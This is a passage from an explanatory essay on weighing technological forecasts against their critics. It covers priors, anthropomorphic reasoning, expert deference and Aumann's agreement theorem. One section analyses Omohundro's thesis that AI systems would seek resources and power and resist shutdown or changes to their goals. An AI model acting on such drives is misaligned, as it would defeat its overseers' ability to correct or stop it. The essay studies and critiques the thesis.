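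But someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. A century divides into a hundred single years or into a series of tenfold steps, and equal shares of one division are very unequal shares of the other. For a continuous quantity such as time, the choice appears in the formula itself:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

Here p(x) is the probability density a person ends up with, and m(x) is a starting density that sets how much weight each part of the scale gets. If the person knows nothing else, entropy is highest when p equals m. So someone who starts with a scale even in years ends up with probabilities even in years, and the same holds for a scale even in powers of ten. Maximizing entropy gives no way to choose the starting scale.

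Sometimes the situation determines how to assign probabilities. Swapping the labels on two lottery balls would give nobody a reason to change any estimate, so every combination is equally likely. Future years aren't interchangeable, because their order matters. An even spread over a logarithmic scale suits someone so ignorant that changing units, say from seconds to years, would make no difference to their estimate, but hardly anyone is that ignorant about a technology. And if the future has no last year, probability can't be spread evenly over all years, because it could always be spread more thinly. The critic has to choose a final year, and the answer depends on that choice.

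Yudkowsky's boldest example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. He suggests that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week, and that this sounds strange only because people are used to human timescales. A week contains about 10⁴⁹ Planck times, a tiny unit from fundamental physics. If probability is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, "less than a week" gets 81%, "more than a century" gets 13%, and everything between gets 6%. But no computer does anything in a Planck time, and if the scale starts at one second, "less than a week" falls to 33%.

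Yudkowsky also counts computing steps. He argues that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between is a narrow target. At two billion steps a second, these limits are about six days and 160 years, which he rounds to a week and a century. Only the full claim, "less than a week or more than a century", is an anti-prediction. To reach "less than a week", he adds that a slower AI would lose out to a faster one, which is a claim about competition between AI projects and needs evidence like any other forecast. He himself calls this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. One reader complained in the comments that he kept arguing that an explosive takeoff was possible as if that made it inevitable.

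### "It need not be like us"

Anthropomorphic reasoning means predicting how a non-human system will behave from how a human would behave in its place. Someone might say that an AI system will resent dull work because a person would. The usual rebuttal is that the system need not be like us.

The objection that a forecast relies on anthropomorphic reasoning is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes a reason to believe the forecast without giving a reason to think it false. Even if the objection is completely sound, a listener should only return to the probability they gave the forecast before hearing the comparison with people. Critics often talk as though they had shown that probability to be zero.

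The same thing happens in arguments about how to control AI. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined a future in which people and machines live together and form social bonds. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) extracts from his story the forecast that such bonds will hold a mixed society together. It counters with the argument that an AI will be too alien for human social pressures to control. The possibility that an AI may not care what others think of it is enough to undercut Kurzweil's forecast, but anyone who claims that it will not care is making a new forecast and needs evidence for it.

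Critics who want the stronger conclusion usually use an anti-prediction. They say human-like minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so any particular machine will almost certainly not have one. The problem of scale is worse here than it was for time, because seconds and years measure the same thing, but there is no agreed way to measure what fraction of possible minds are of a given kind. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that drawing a space with humour along one axis is easy but doesn't show which minds are physically possible. Engineers also don't pick designs at random from the range of possible minds.

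Another commenter defended the expectation that aliens would have a sense of humour, arguing that useful traits tend to appear repeatedly, so humans probably have a good share of any common traits. Rhyme, for example, helps any creature remember a poem if hearing one word brings similar-sounding words to mind, even though it looks like a human quirk. A third commenter replied that there must be many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a mind with no social life would have little use for humour.

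This exchange is more useful than counting minds because both sides discuss what would cause the trait. A listener can do the same by asking what produces a trait in people and whether anything similar operates in the machine. People fear death largely because evolution favoured ancestors who avoided it. A chess program didn't evolve that way, so the human comparison gives little reason to expect it to protect itself. But it might still do so because it can't win at chess if someone switches it off.

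### From "not like us" to a new forecast

In a well-known 2008 forecast, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. Armstrong and colleagues examine his example of a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Omohundro argued that this goal would lead it to improve and protect itself, acquire resources and power, restate its goal as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score), and defend that function against change.

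The forecast doesn't depend on machines being like people, so pointing out that they need not be like us doesn't count against it. It doesn't support the forecast either. People who reject human motives for a machine often assume that it must be a ruthless maximizer, but it could have other motives.

Armstrong and colleagues separate a weak form of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI of ordinary design could end up with these drives, from a strong form, that such systems would very likely have them. They consider the weak form nearly certain, because each change makes the chess computer better at its original goal and so fits its programming. The chess example doesn't establish the strong form, because it shows one path to the drives but not how many systems would take it.

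They test the strong form on humans. Armstrong himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued elsewhere that an AI could have any motivation a human can have. If so, and if nearly all intelligent systems develop the drives, people should have them too, but many don't. Financial traders come closest to maximizing something, and only at work. Plenty of people turn down high-powered careers, and few try to make themselves more rational. Some have opposed it on principle, such as the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, so people who lack that desire should count against it.

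Humans serve here only as a known example of intelligence without the drives. Nobody is predicting that AI systems will behave like people, so this isn't anthropomorphic reasoning. One example refutes the claim that every intelligent system has the drives, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that such systems very likely have them, because humans may be unusual. A defender of the strong form could say that most AI systems will have different motives from these people, or that the people would develop the drives if made superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but see no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

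Another part of the argument uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit anyone whose choices don't maximize the expected value of some utility function. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and three pennies less. Omohundro expected an AI to notice such weaknesses and remove them by becoming an expected utility maximizer.

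Armstrong and colleagues give several reasons why an AI might not turn itself into an expected utility maximizer. No real machine can calculate the expected value of every action, so the AI would get only part of the benefit of changing. It might also risk losing something it values, because a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. People fall for extended warranties but rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly, and an AI that lost equally little would face little pressure to change. A group of AI systems might agree to stay imperfectly rational to preserve cohesion. The pressure to change would be strongest among competitors ready to exploit every weakness.

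Knowing that an AI has become a maximizer is almost no help in predicting its behaviour, since any series of decisions maximizes some utility function if the function is complicated enough. To predict a dangerous drive to acquire resources, a forecaster must also assume that realistic systems are alike enough for general claims about them to hold, and that their drives are strong enough to override everything else. Simple goals would make both assumptions more likely. With the assumptions about human motives and the benefits of maximizing, the forecast rests on four assumptions. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. The drives could still emerge in some other way, so 41% isn't the probability of the strong form itself.

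Armstrong and colleagues also argue from critics' record on a closely related thesis, that AI systems will be dangerous unless their designers take exceptional care. Critics, sometimes in a conference audience, have often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and the thesis's defenders have found a flaw in each one. Listeners should therefore be suspicious of the next easy solution until other people have examined it. The failures are also some evidence for the thesis, since a false claim should eventually meet a sound objection, but the evidence is weak because hasty objections often fail against false claims too.

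The strong form may be most useful as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves that economists draw without believing that every shopper follows them. A designer could then explain where a particular AI departs from Omohundro's model and whether this makes it safer.

### When people are a good guide

The case for anthropomorphic prediction is strongest for language models. Developers train a language model to predict text written mostly by people, and it gets better at this by picking up patterns in that writing, including the ways people argue, flatter, apologize and joke. Yudkowsky's anti-prediction about humour concerns aliens, which would have no history in common with us. Anyone who applied it to language models would have wrongly expected them not to joke. Forecasting a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing whether it finds anything funny.

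This argument supports human comparisons for some traits more than others. Human writing contains a lot of chemistry and law, but people rarely write down how they can tell that a ball will roll into a bucket. We should therefore expect models to resemble people more in what people put into words than in what they do without thinking. Recent tests allow a partial check, although they measure what models can do and provide much less evidence about what goals models might have.

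General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* starts from a statistical method that places AI models and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, on one scale of difficulty. The lab added groups of people to the scale as if they were models. Anyone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about everyday life, but models that solve the chemistry problem often fail the common-sense question. With all 38 benchmarks included, the scale wrongly ranked average people above experts, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that are hard for models.

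The lab then removed eight benchmarks of this kind, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. The expected order returned, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. So human ideas of difficulty apply fairly well to models in technical subjects and badly outside them. Sparse data probably explain part of the breakdown, since most groups had only two to four scores and no average people had taken the hard tests.

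The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four skills. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts 81.2%, while skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed average people but not experts. Even that is uncertain, because in four of the lab's ten runs of the analysis, average people were still ahead of the models. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, so it had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

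Simple visual tasks produce some of the oddest results. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, against 90.1% for people. We can safely assume that a person with a doctorate in physics can tell the time, but we can't safely assume the same of a model that answers physics questions at that level.

Some comparisons with humans do apply to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Schoolchildren learn to add large numbers the same way, so a forecaster who reasoned from children would have predicted this improvement.

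### How fast AI crosses the human range

Yudkowsky has also argued that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability. According to *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he sees the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein as tiny. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky called 30 IQ points a "tiny little mental difference" compared with redesigning the brain (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). AI Impacts thinks the human range is substantial compared with the space below it.

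The claim that AI will pass quickly through the human range is an anti-prediction: if that range is a small part of all possible ability, it would be a coincidence for AI progress to linger there. But the range has to be narrow on the scale along which AI progresses. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference from nearly identical human brains to a narrow range of ability. Two engines of the same design can perform very differently if one has a cracked seal. Yudkowsky himself said that 30 IQ points seem to make a very large difference to people's practical output, so the human range is narrow when measured by brain design but wide when measured by results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and criticizes ranking minds on a single scale with humans as the benchmark.

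Elo ratings are a good measure of chess performance. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), beginners are rated about 800, the best human rating ever is 2882, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020. The human range therefore covers about three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best program of 2020. That share will shrink if programs keep improving, but it was large while they were crossing the human range. The crossing took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, although the evidence for the early ratings is poor.

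Other games also took decades. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates more than 30 years for Go, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 for draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) puts the time to reach a high professional level in that video game at about 21 years. Programs crossed the human range much faster in recognizing objects in photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), they needed at least 14 years to match untrained people but only three more to pass a trained person. The untrained group was five people, including the researchers.

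| Task | Human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to above the best human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Recognizing photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

These times depend on where the range begins. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs once lost to children even with a large head start, and took twenty years to progress from there to beating the world's best players. But they took only six months to progress from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion. Yudkowsky's claim looks much more convincing if the range starts at professional level than if it starts at beginner level.

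Language models have moved through the range of human ability faster than the game programs did, though how much faster depends on the measurement. On the Policy Lab's single scale of technical tests, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. The lab forecast that they would pass top performers in October 2027, about five years after passing average people. Its later analysis puts every model since 2023 above all human groups in scientific knowledge, which would make the crossing much shorter, but the lab says that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* finds that models overtook good 13- and 14-year-old students in 2023–2024 and knew enough for most graduate-level questions by 2024–2025. A student usually needs most of a decade to make the same progress.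 Yet the models' progress was almost always steady and did not suddenly change pace as they passed human levels.

At work, models have been above the human range on some tasks and below it on others at the same time, so no single date marks when AI crossed it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers judged models' results on thousands of tasks from real jobs. Across all the models, 60% of the results were at least minimally sufficient, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were superior. A third of the results were therefore good enough to use but no better than human work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 the leading systems passed expert level on a growing number of tasks, but only bounded and well-specified ones.

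Every crossing in the table took at least three years, so anyone who expected AI to cross the human range in weeks only because the range seemed narrow should drop that expectation. But people did nearly all the research behind those crossings, and Yudkowsky expects a much faster one because he thinks AI systems will improve themselves. The table provides little evidence about that forecast, which rests on separate reasons.

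Even a rapid rise past human ability might not put one project far ahead of the rest. An audience member at the 2011 debate asked whether a quick rise from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make such a lead more likely. Yudkowsky thought so. Hanson replied that it depends on how fast everyone else is improving, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

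## Comparing what the forecaster and the critic know

A forecaster and a critic often disagree because each has seen facts that the other hasn't. A listener who knows how their information overlaps can sometimes work out what to believe without deciding which of them reasons better.

### Contained, containing and overlapping information

Suppose the question is whether the next prototype of the new battery will pass its durability test. The forecaster has watched the tests of ten earlier prototypes, and seven passed. The critic has watched four tests, and one prototype passed. The rule of succession is an old formula for turning counts like these into probabilities:

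probability of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first test, and that nobody has a reason to expect one prototype to do better than another. It gives the forecaster 8/12, or 67%, and the critic 2/6, or 33%.

If the critic's four prototypes are among the forecaster's ten, he knows nothing that she doesn't, and the answer stays at 67%. If they are four different prototypes, then 8 out of 14 have passed, and the answer is 9/16, or 56%. Averaging the two opinions gives 50%, which is too low in both cases because it weights them equally. The critic's tests add no information in the first case, and in the second he has only four tests to her ten.

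The critic may instead have watched all ten of the forecaster's tests as well as his own four. His estimate would then be 56%, and the listener should agree with it. If he watched only some of her tests, the listener has to find out which ones to avoid counting any prototype twice.

| The critic's four prototypes | Combined record | Chance that the next one passes |
|---|---|---|
| All four are among the forecaster's ten | 7 of 10 | 67% |
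| Two are among her ten, and both failed | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| Two are among her ten, and one of them passed | 7 of 12 | 57% |
| None is among her ten | 8 of 14 | 56% |

Averaging would be right if the critic had watched ten separate tests and seen three passes, because the combined record would then be 10 out of 20. But you can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence is behind it. Aumann (1976) makes this point in *Agreeing to Disagree* with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen three heads in four tosses gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen a single toss land heads.

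In the same way, the critic's 33% could come from one failed prototype, from one pass in four tests, or from 33 passes in a hundred. Combining each of these records with the forecaster's ten separate tests would give 62%, 56% and 37% respectively. A listener should therefore ask the critic for his evidence as well as his estimate.

### Deferring to someone who knows more

If someone has all of a listener's evidence and more, and reasons from it at least as well, the listener should adopt that person's probability. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats his local weather forecaster this way. If she gives rain a 60% chance, so does he. In symbols, for a claim H:

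P(H | the adviser's probability for H is x) = x

Elga trusts her information and also her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. Philosophers usually credit this distinction to Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). We trust some experts because they have more data, and others because they are better at working out what data show. The battery forecaster may have seen every test and still predict sales poorly, while a critic with a fraction of her data may predict them very well.

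Either kind of trust can fail without the other. A drunk weather forecaster has plenty of information and can't use it properly. A sober one may be missing something, as in Elga's example of a man who has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance, he shouldn't adopt her figure, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom we treat like this a "guru". If P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X for what the listener knows and she doesn't, the rule is:

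P(H | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X)

For example, a listener who works for a safety regulator might know that the regulator is about to approve the new battery. If the forecaster would consider approval twice as likely for a battery that will succeed as for one that will fail, learning of it would move her odds of success from 7:3 to 14:3. The listener should then put the chance of success at 82%, although nobody in the public argument has given a figure that high.

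Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster said it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because we may be bad at recognizing good advisers. Experts may also doubt their own expertise, and *Deference done better* shows that the usual formulas for deference then fail. It proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to use their opinions rather than your own for any decision. On that view, a bus company defers to the battery forecaster if, whatever a new depot costs, it would rather use her probability than its own.

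A listener also cannot defer completely to both sides and average their probabilities when they differ. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no consistent set of probabilities allows this if the two might disagree. To see why, suppose 90% is the highest figure that either the forecaster or the critic would ever give. A listener who defers to the forecaster should be at 90% on hearing her give that figure. But the critic's figure cannot be higher, so if there is any chance that it will be lower, the listener already expects the average to be below 90%. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to more ways of combining opinions. They also consider avoiding the problem by trusting each expert less than perfectly.

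### The same evidence, different conclusions

When the forecaster and the critic have seen the same evidence, they must differ in their judgement or their starting points. Elga argues that people who regard each other as equally good judges should then give both opinions the same weight. He imagines two friends watching a horse race, one confident that horse A won and the other equally confident that horse B did. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every such disagreement. After many races, without learning any of the results, the first friend would be almost certain of being the better judge. It would be absurd to conclude that from the disagreements alone.

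A listener to a technological dispute can make the same mistake by deciding that the forecaster is wrong and then counting this as evidence that she is a poor forecaster. Elga's rule is to judge each person's reliability as one would have before thinking about the disputed question, while taking account of the circumstances. For example, if one friend can't think straight in the heat and the race took place on a very hot day, the other may reasonably be 80% sure of being right.

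The circumstances can include how absurd an answer is. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can be confident the second has made a mistake, because people who get such an absurd answer usually have. A listener can likewise discount a critic who says the battery will cost a thousand times more than any other, even if the critic is usually as reliable as the forecaster.

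Some philosophers hold that a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their view, however many equally qualified people disagree. That may be the right account of what makes the forecaster rational, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell whether the forecaster or the critic has judged the evidence correctly.

### Why two ideal reasoners would end up agreeing

Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

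The proof starts with the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. The forecaster's private information divides this set into groups. If it is common knowledge that her probability is 67%, it must be 67% in every group, and therefore 67% across the whole set. If the critic's 33% were common knowledge too, the same reasoning would make the probability 33% across the same set, which contradicts the 67%.

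A forecaster and a critic can each know the other's figure and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a firm has built one of four equally likely battery designs, A, B, C or D, and only A and D will sell. The forecaster knows only whether the design is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the critic knows only whether it is D. The firm has in fact built A. The forecaster therefore narrows it down to A or B and puts the chance that it will sell at 50%, while the critic narrows it down to A, B or C and puts the chance at 33%. Each can work out the other's figure before hearing it.

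The forecaster and the critic then share their estimates. From the critic's 33%, the forecaster can infer only that the design isn't D. She already knew that, so she stays at 50%. If she had been choosing between C and D, she would have concluded that it was C and dropped to zero. Because she didn't, the critic infers that the design isn't C and raises his estimate to 50%. He ends up at her original estimate because her information included all of his.

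*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person's information can take only a finite number of forms. It can last any number of rounds, and both people may repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round.

The forecaster and the critic may also agree on a worse answer than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose a battery works if its two electrodes are of the same type and fails otherwise, and each electrode is equally likely to be either of two types, independently of the other. The forecaster has inspected one electrode and the critic the other. Both put the chance that the battery works at 50% whatever they saw, so repeating their figures tells them nothing new. If either said which type they had seen, the other would know whether the battery works. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis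 show that such cases are rare, because almost any change to the underlying probabilities would make an exact figure reveal the evidence. But people round their figures to the nearest 5% or 10%, and few listeners could infer the evidence even from an exact figure, so debating test results is much more useful than exchanging percentages.

### Why real disputes last

Real forecasters and critics meet almost none of the theorem's conditions. They often start from different probabilities, for instance because they disagree about which past technologies are similar to the new one. They may also interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. A critic who believes that battery firms publish good cost figures mainly when they need rescue money will be less confident in the forecast after seeing such figures, while the forecaster will be more confident.

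Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other still disagree strongly about probabilities. He considered that this might count against the assumption that people start from the same probabilities, but he thought the people who disagree might instead suspect each other of systematic biases, such as disregarding unpleasant information. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds four more assumptions hidden in the proof. One is that both people commonly know that each of them revises beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule, and another is that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If any of the four is weakened, even people who start from the same probabilities can continue to disagree.

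Time is another obstacle to agreement. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Aaronson showed in 2005 that two ideal reasoners can come within a margin ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of messages at most proportional to 1/(ε²δ). The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the subject is. For a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points, the expression equals 1,000, and few public disputes last for even ten exchanges. More recent work, including *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), replaces perfect rationality with the weaker requirement of well-calibrated probabilities, but the parties must still follow a set procedure.

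A long dispute doesn't prove that either side is being unreasonable. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, provided that nobody claims complete certainty and then meets disagreement. In one of their examples, an expert says 75% every time, while the other person says 25% twice before agreeing. A stubborn critic may therefore be stubborn because he knows more. But the theorem proves only that some background would make the conversation rational, and the proof constructs that background to fit the conversation. Stubbornness can still be a sign of bias, but a listener can't be sure of that from the transcript alone.

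### Objections the forecaster had already allowed for

A critic's information may be correct and important but already known to the forecaster. The earlier calculation lowered the forecast from 70% to 43% because of a 60% chance that the firm's accounts left out failed cells. It assumed that the forecaster had never considered that flaw.

Suppose she had already given the flaw a 20% chance when she settled on 70%. Her figure was then an average of the base rate, 25%, if the flaw exists and some higher figure, c, if it doesn't:

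0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × c = 70%, so c = 81.25%

If the critic's argument raises the chance of the flaw to 60%, the new credence is:

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 81.25% = 47.5%, or about 48%

A listener who forgets her allowance and arrives at 43% has counted part of the objection twice. If the critic proves that the flaw exists, the allowance makes no difference, and the forecast returns to 25%. A failed objection can leave her more confident than before. If an audit clears the accounts, the forecast should rise to 81%, because she no longer has to allow for the flaw.

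Forecasters often say that they have already taken an objection into account, and a listener can test this by asking what probability they would give if the objection were certainly mistaken. If the battery forecaster still says 70%, she made no allowance for it. If she gives a higher figure, c, the size of her allowance follows from it:

allowance = (c − 70%) ÷ (c − 25%)

Since c can't exceed 100%, her allowance can't have been more than 40%. If she claims to have thought the flaw more likely than not, either she misremembers or her figures are inconsistent. This cap also limits how much her allowance can affect the revised forecast. With a 60% chance of the flaw, the largest possible allowance gives a forecast of 55%, so the revised forecast must lie between 43% and 55%.

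When nobody can ask the forecaster whether she considered the flaw, the listener has to look for indirect signs. If engineers had been discussing the flaw for years before she made the forecast, she probably knew about it. A mention in her caveats is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often add caveats after choosing the number. Her calculation is better evidence. If she took the firm's cost figures at face value, she left the flaw out of the forecast, even if she mentions it elsewhere.

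### Arguments that a listener can check

If the critic sets out an argument in full, the listener can examine it directly instead of relying on what the forecaster and the critic know. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is "argument screens off authority". An expert's opinion is usually worth having because it tends to rest on good reasons. Once the listener has all of those reasons and can assess them, the expert's holding the opinion is no further evidence for it.

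The battery forecaster's cost data have a likelihood ratio of 7, and her opinion might have the same ratio for a listener who has never seen the data. The data alone raise the starting odds of 1:3 to 7:3, or 70%. Multiplying by the ratio for her opinion as well would give 49:3, or 94%, but that would count the data twice, because her opinion came from them. A listener who has studied the data properly should stay at 70%.

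A critic's standing matters least when a listener can check the whole argument. If the critic shows that the forecaster added up a column of figures wrongly, it doesn't matter whether the critic is a professor or a schoolboy. But listeners can't check most objections to technological forecasts so completely. A listener may follow every step of an objection and still not know that engineers answered it ten years ago. The critic's standing then matters, because an expert would probably have heard of the answer and wouldn't have raised the objection.

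Suppose the critic makes an objection that would return the battery forecast to 25% if it were sound, and the listener can find nothing wrong with it. Suppose also that when experts make objections that look this good to outsiders, 90% are sound, but when amateurs make them, only 40% are, because specialists know an answer to the rest. Averaging as before, the listener should lower the forecast to about 30% if the critic is an expert, but only to 52% if he is an amateur, even if both use the same words.

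The listener's own ability to judge arguments also matters. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) discusses a mother who believes that Google is overvalued. Her family could argue with her about Google, but they could also point out that the success stories she reads online leave out everyone who went bust, or that all her relatives think her plan is a bad idea. Those last two points are reasons for her to ask how often people in her position turn out to be right. A listener who finds a critic's argument compelling can ask the same question, and someone who has often been won over by the last person to speak should change their mind less than the argument seems to require.

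A listener should still think about the arguments. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes strong from weak deference to experts and argues that only weak deference is suitable in court or wherever people must publicly justify their reliance on experts. A company that has to explain its investment to shareholders is in much the same position, so it will need to say why the critic's objection persuaded it as well as who the critic was.

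### Evidence that the listener has not seen

Missing counterarguments are one kind of unseen evidence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has argued that we often have reason to doubt our views on difficult questions just because we know there is a great deal of relevant evidence we have never seen. Nearly everyone who follows a dispute about a new technology has read only a few of the hundreds of articles on it and has seen none of the laboratory records.

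Unseen evidence doesn't automatically favour either side. If a listener knows only about the critic's four prototypes, of which one passed, and then hears that a laboratory has tested a hundred more, they should stay at 33% until the results come out, provided the four are a fair sample. They should still expect the results to change that estimate. The greater danger is that someone selected the four. If they came from the forecaster's ten, the critic picked all three failures and only one of the seven successes. A random choice of four from those ten would include all three failures only once in thirty times. This selection will badly mislead a listener who has heard only the critic, though anyone with the full record can disregard it.

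Taken too far, Ballantyne's point would leave nobody with an opinion about anything complicated, because there is always more to read. It is most serious when a listener has reason to think the missing evidence differs from what they have seen. Someone who learned about the battery only from its manufacturer should worry much more than someone who picked ten articles at random.

Confidential evidence is harder to weigh because the listener can't read it. Suppose the critic's reply has lowered a listener's credence in the forecast to 40%, and the forecaster then says that she has seen an excellent test result but has promised not to reveal it. If forecasters say such things about 60% of the batteries that later succeed and 30% of those that fail, her statement is itself evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:3 and the credence to 57%. If she could publish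 the result and it had a ratio of 10, the credence would rise to 87%. Secrecy therefore makes her evidence much less useful to other people, even if she is completely honest.

The listener should also ask whether the secret test was already part of her original 70%. If it was, counting it again would be a mistake. But the forecast should still fall less than it would if she had only public evidence, because the critic doesn't know about the test and has attacked only part of her case.

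The reason for the secrecy also matters. A firm that is free to publish all its results but publishes only some is probably holding back the worse ones. If the firm signed a confidentiality agreement before the tests, the agreement covers good and bad results alike, so a listener can infer little from the firm's silence. A forecaster who really has confidential evidence can often use it to predict something that will soon be public, such as whether the firm will order equipment for a full-scale factory by the spring. If she expects that order and most outsiders don't, the listener can wait until the spring and use the outcome to judge her evidence.

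## Judging who is more expert on the disputed point

Listeners who can't check a critic's argument often ask whether the critic or the forecaster is more expert. There may be no single answer, because most forecasts depend on several kinds of knowledge. The battery forecast depends on what a cell will cost in mass production, whether a new membrane can carry ions fast enough without overheating, and how many carmakers will want the battery. A production engineer can judge the cost, an electrochemist can judge the membrane, and someone who sells parts to carmakers may know most about demand. A listener should therefore find the step the two sides dispute and compare their expertise on that step alone.

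The value of an expert's forecast also depends on whether the step needs hard work or a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues point out that project managers often estimate a project's length quite well, provided they aren't directly involved in it. But nobody knows how to predict when someone will solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. If the battery only needs a factory to produce fewer faulty cells, an experienced engineer's estimate of the date is useful. If it needs a material that nobody has discovered, an expert can say what the material must do but probably not when someone will discover it.

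### Experts outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and when studies failed to support him, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks expertise. Ballantyne defines experts as people who have enough of their field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, so an outsider may lack either or both.

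Many questions belong to several fields at once. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether the battery will be on sale within ten years is also such a question, so the forecaster and the critic are probably each an outsider on part of it.

Ballantyne thinks that experts who realize this should become less confident unless they have a good defence. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over to the other field. He doubts that any of these defences is often available. People dismiss other fields easily but not reliably, and anyone who claims to have conclusive evidence has to explain why the debate continues.

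Skills do sometimes carry over. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, which refraction makes appear to be in the wrong place. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots than boys who hadn't. But the same principle applied at both depths, and Ballantyne concludes from the wider research that transferring skills between fields is harder, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. Someone whose skills transfer perfectly still needs the relevant evidence.

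An outside critic can avoid much of this trouble by making a conditional claim. A physicist who has never worked on batteries can say, "If the ions have to move this fast, the membrane will overheat." Ballantyne counts such a claim as part of the critic's own field. The listener can trust the physicist on that claim and ask an electrochemist whether the ions have to move that fast.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne doesn't settle who gets to draw the boundaries between fields, and that he overlooks the good outsiders can do. The objection is serious for technological forecasts because most people who know a new technology well chose to work on it, and few would have done so if they expected it to fail. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers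 recognize, but they add that an outsider must also know how and to whom to defer. One sign that an outside critic knows this is that they can give the specialists' usual reply to an objection and explain what is wrong with it.

### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

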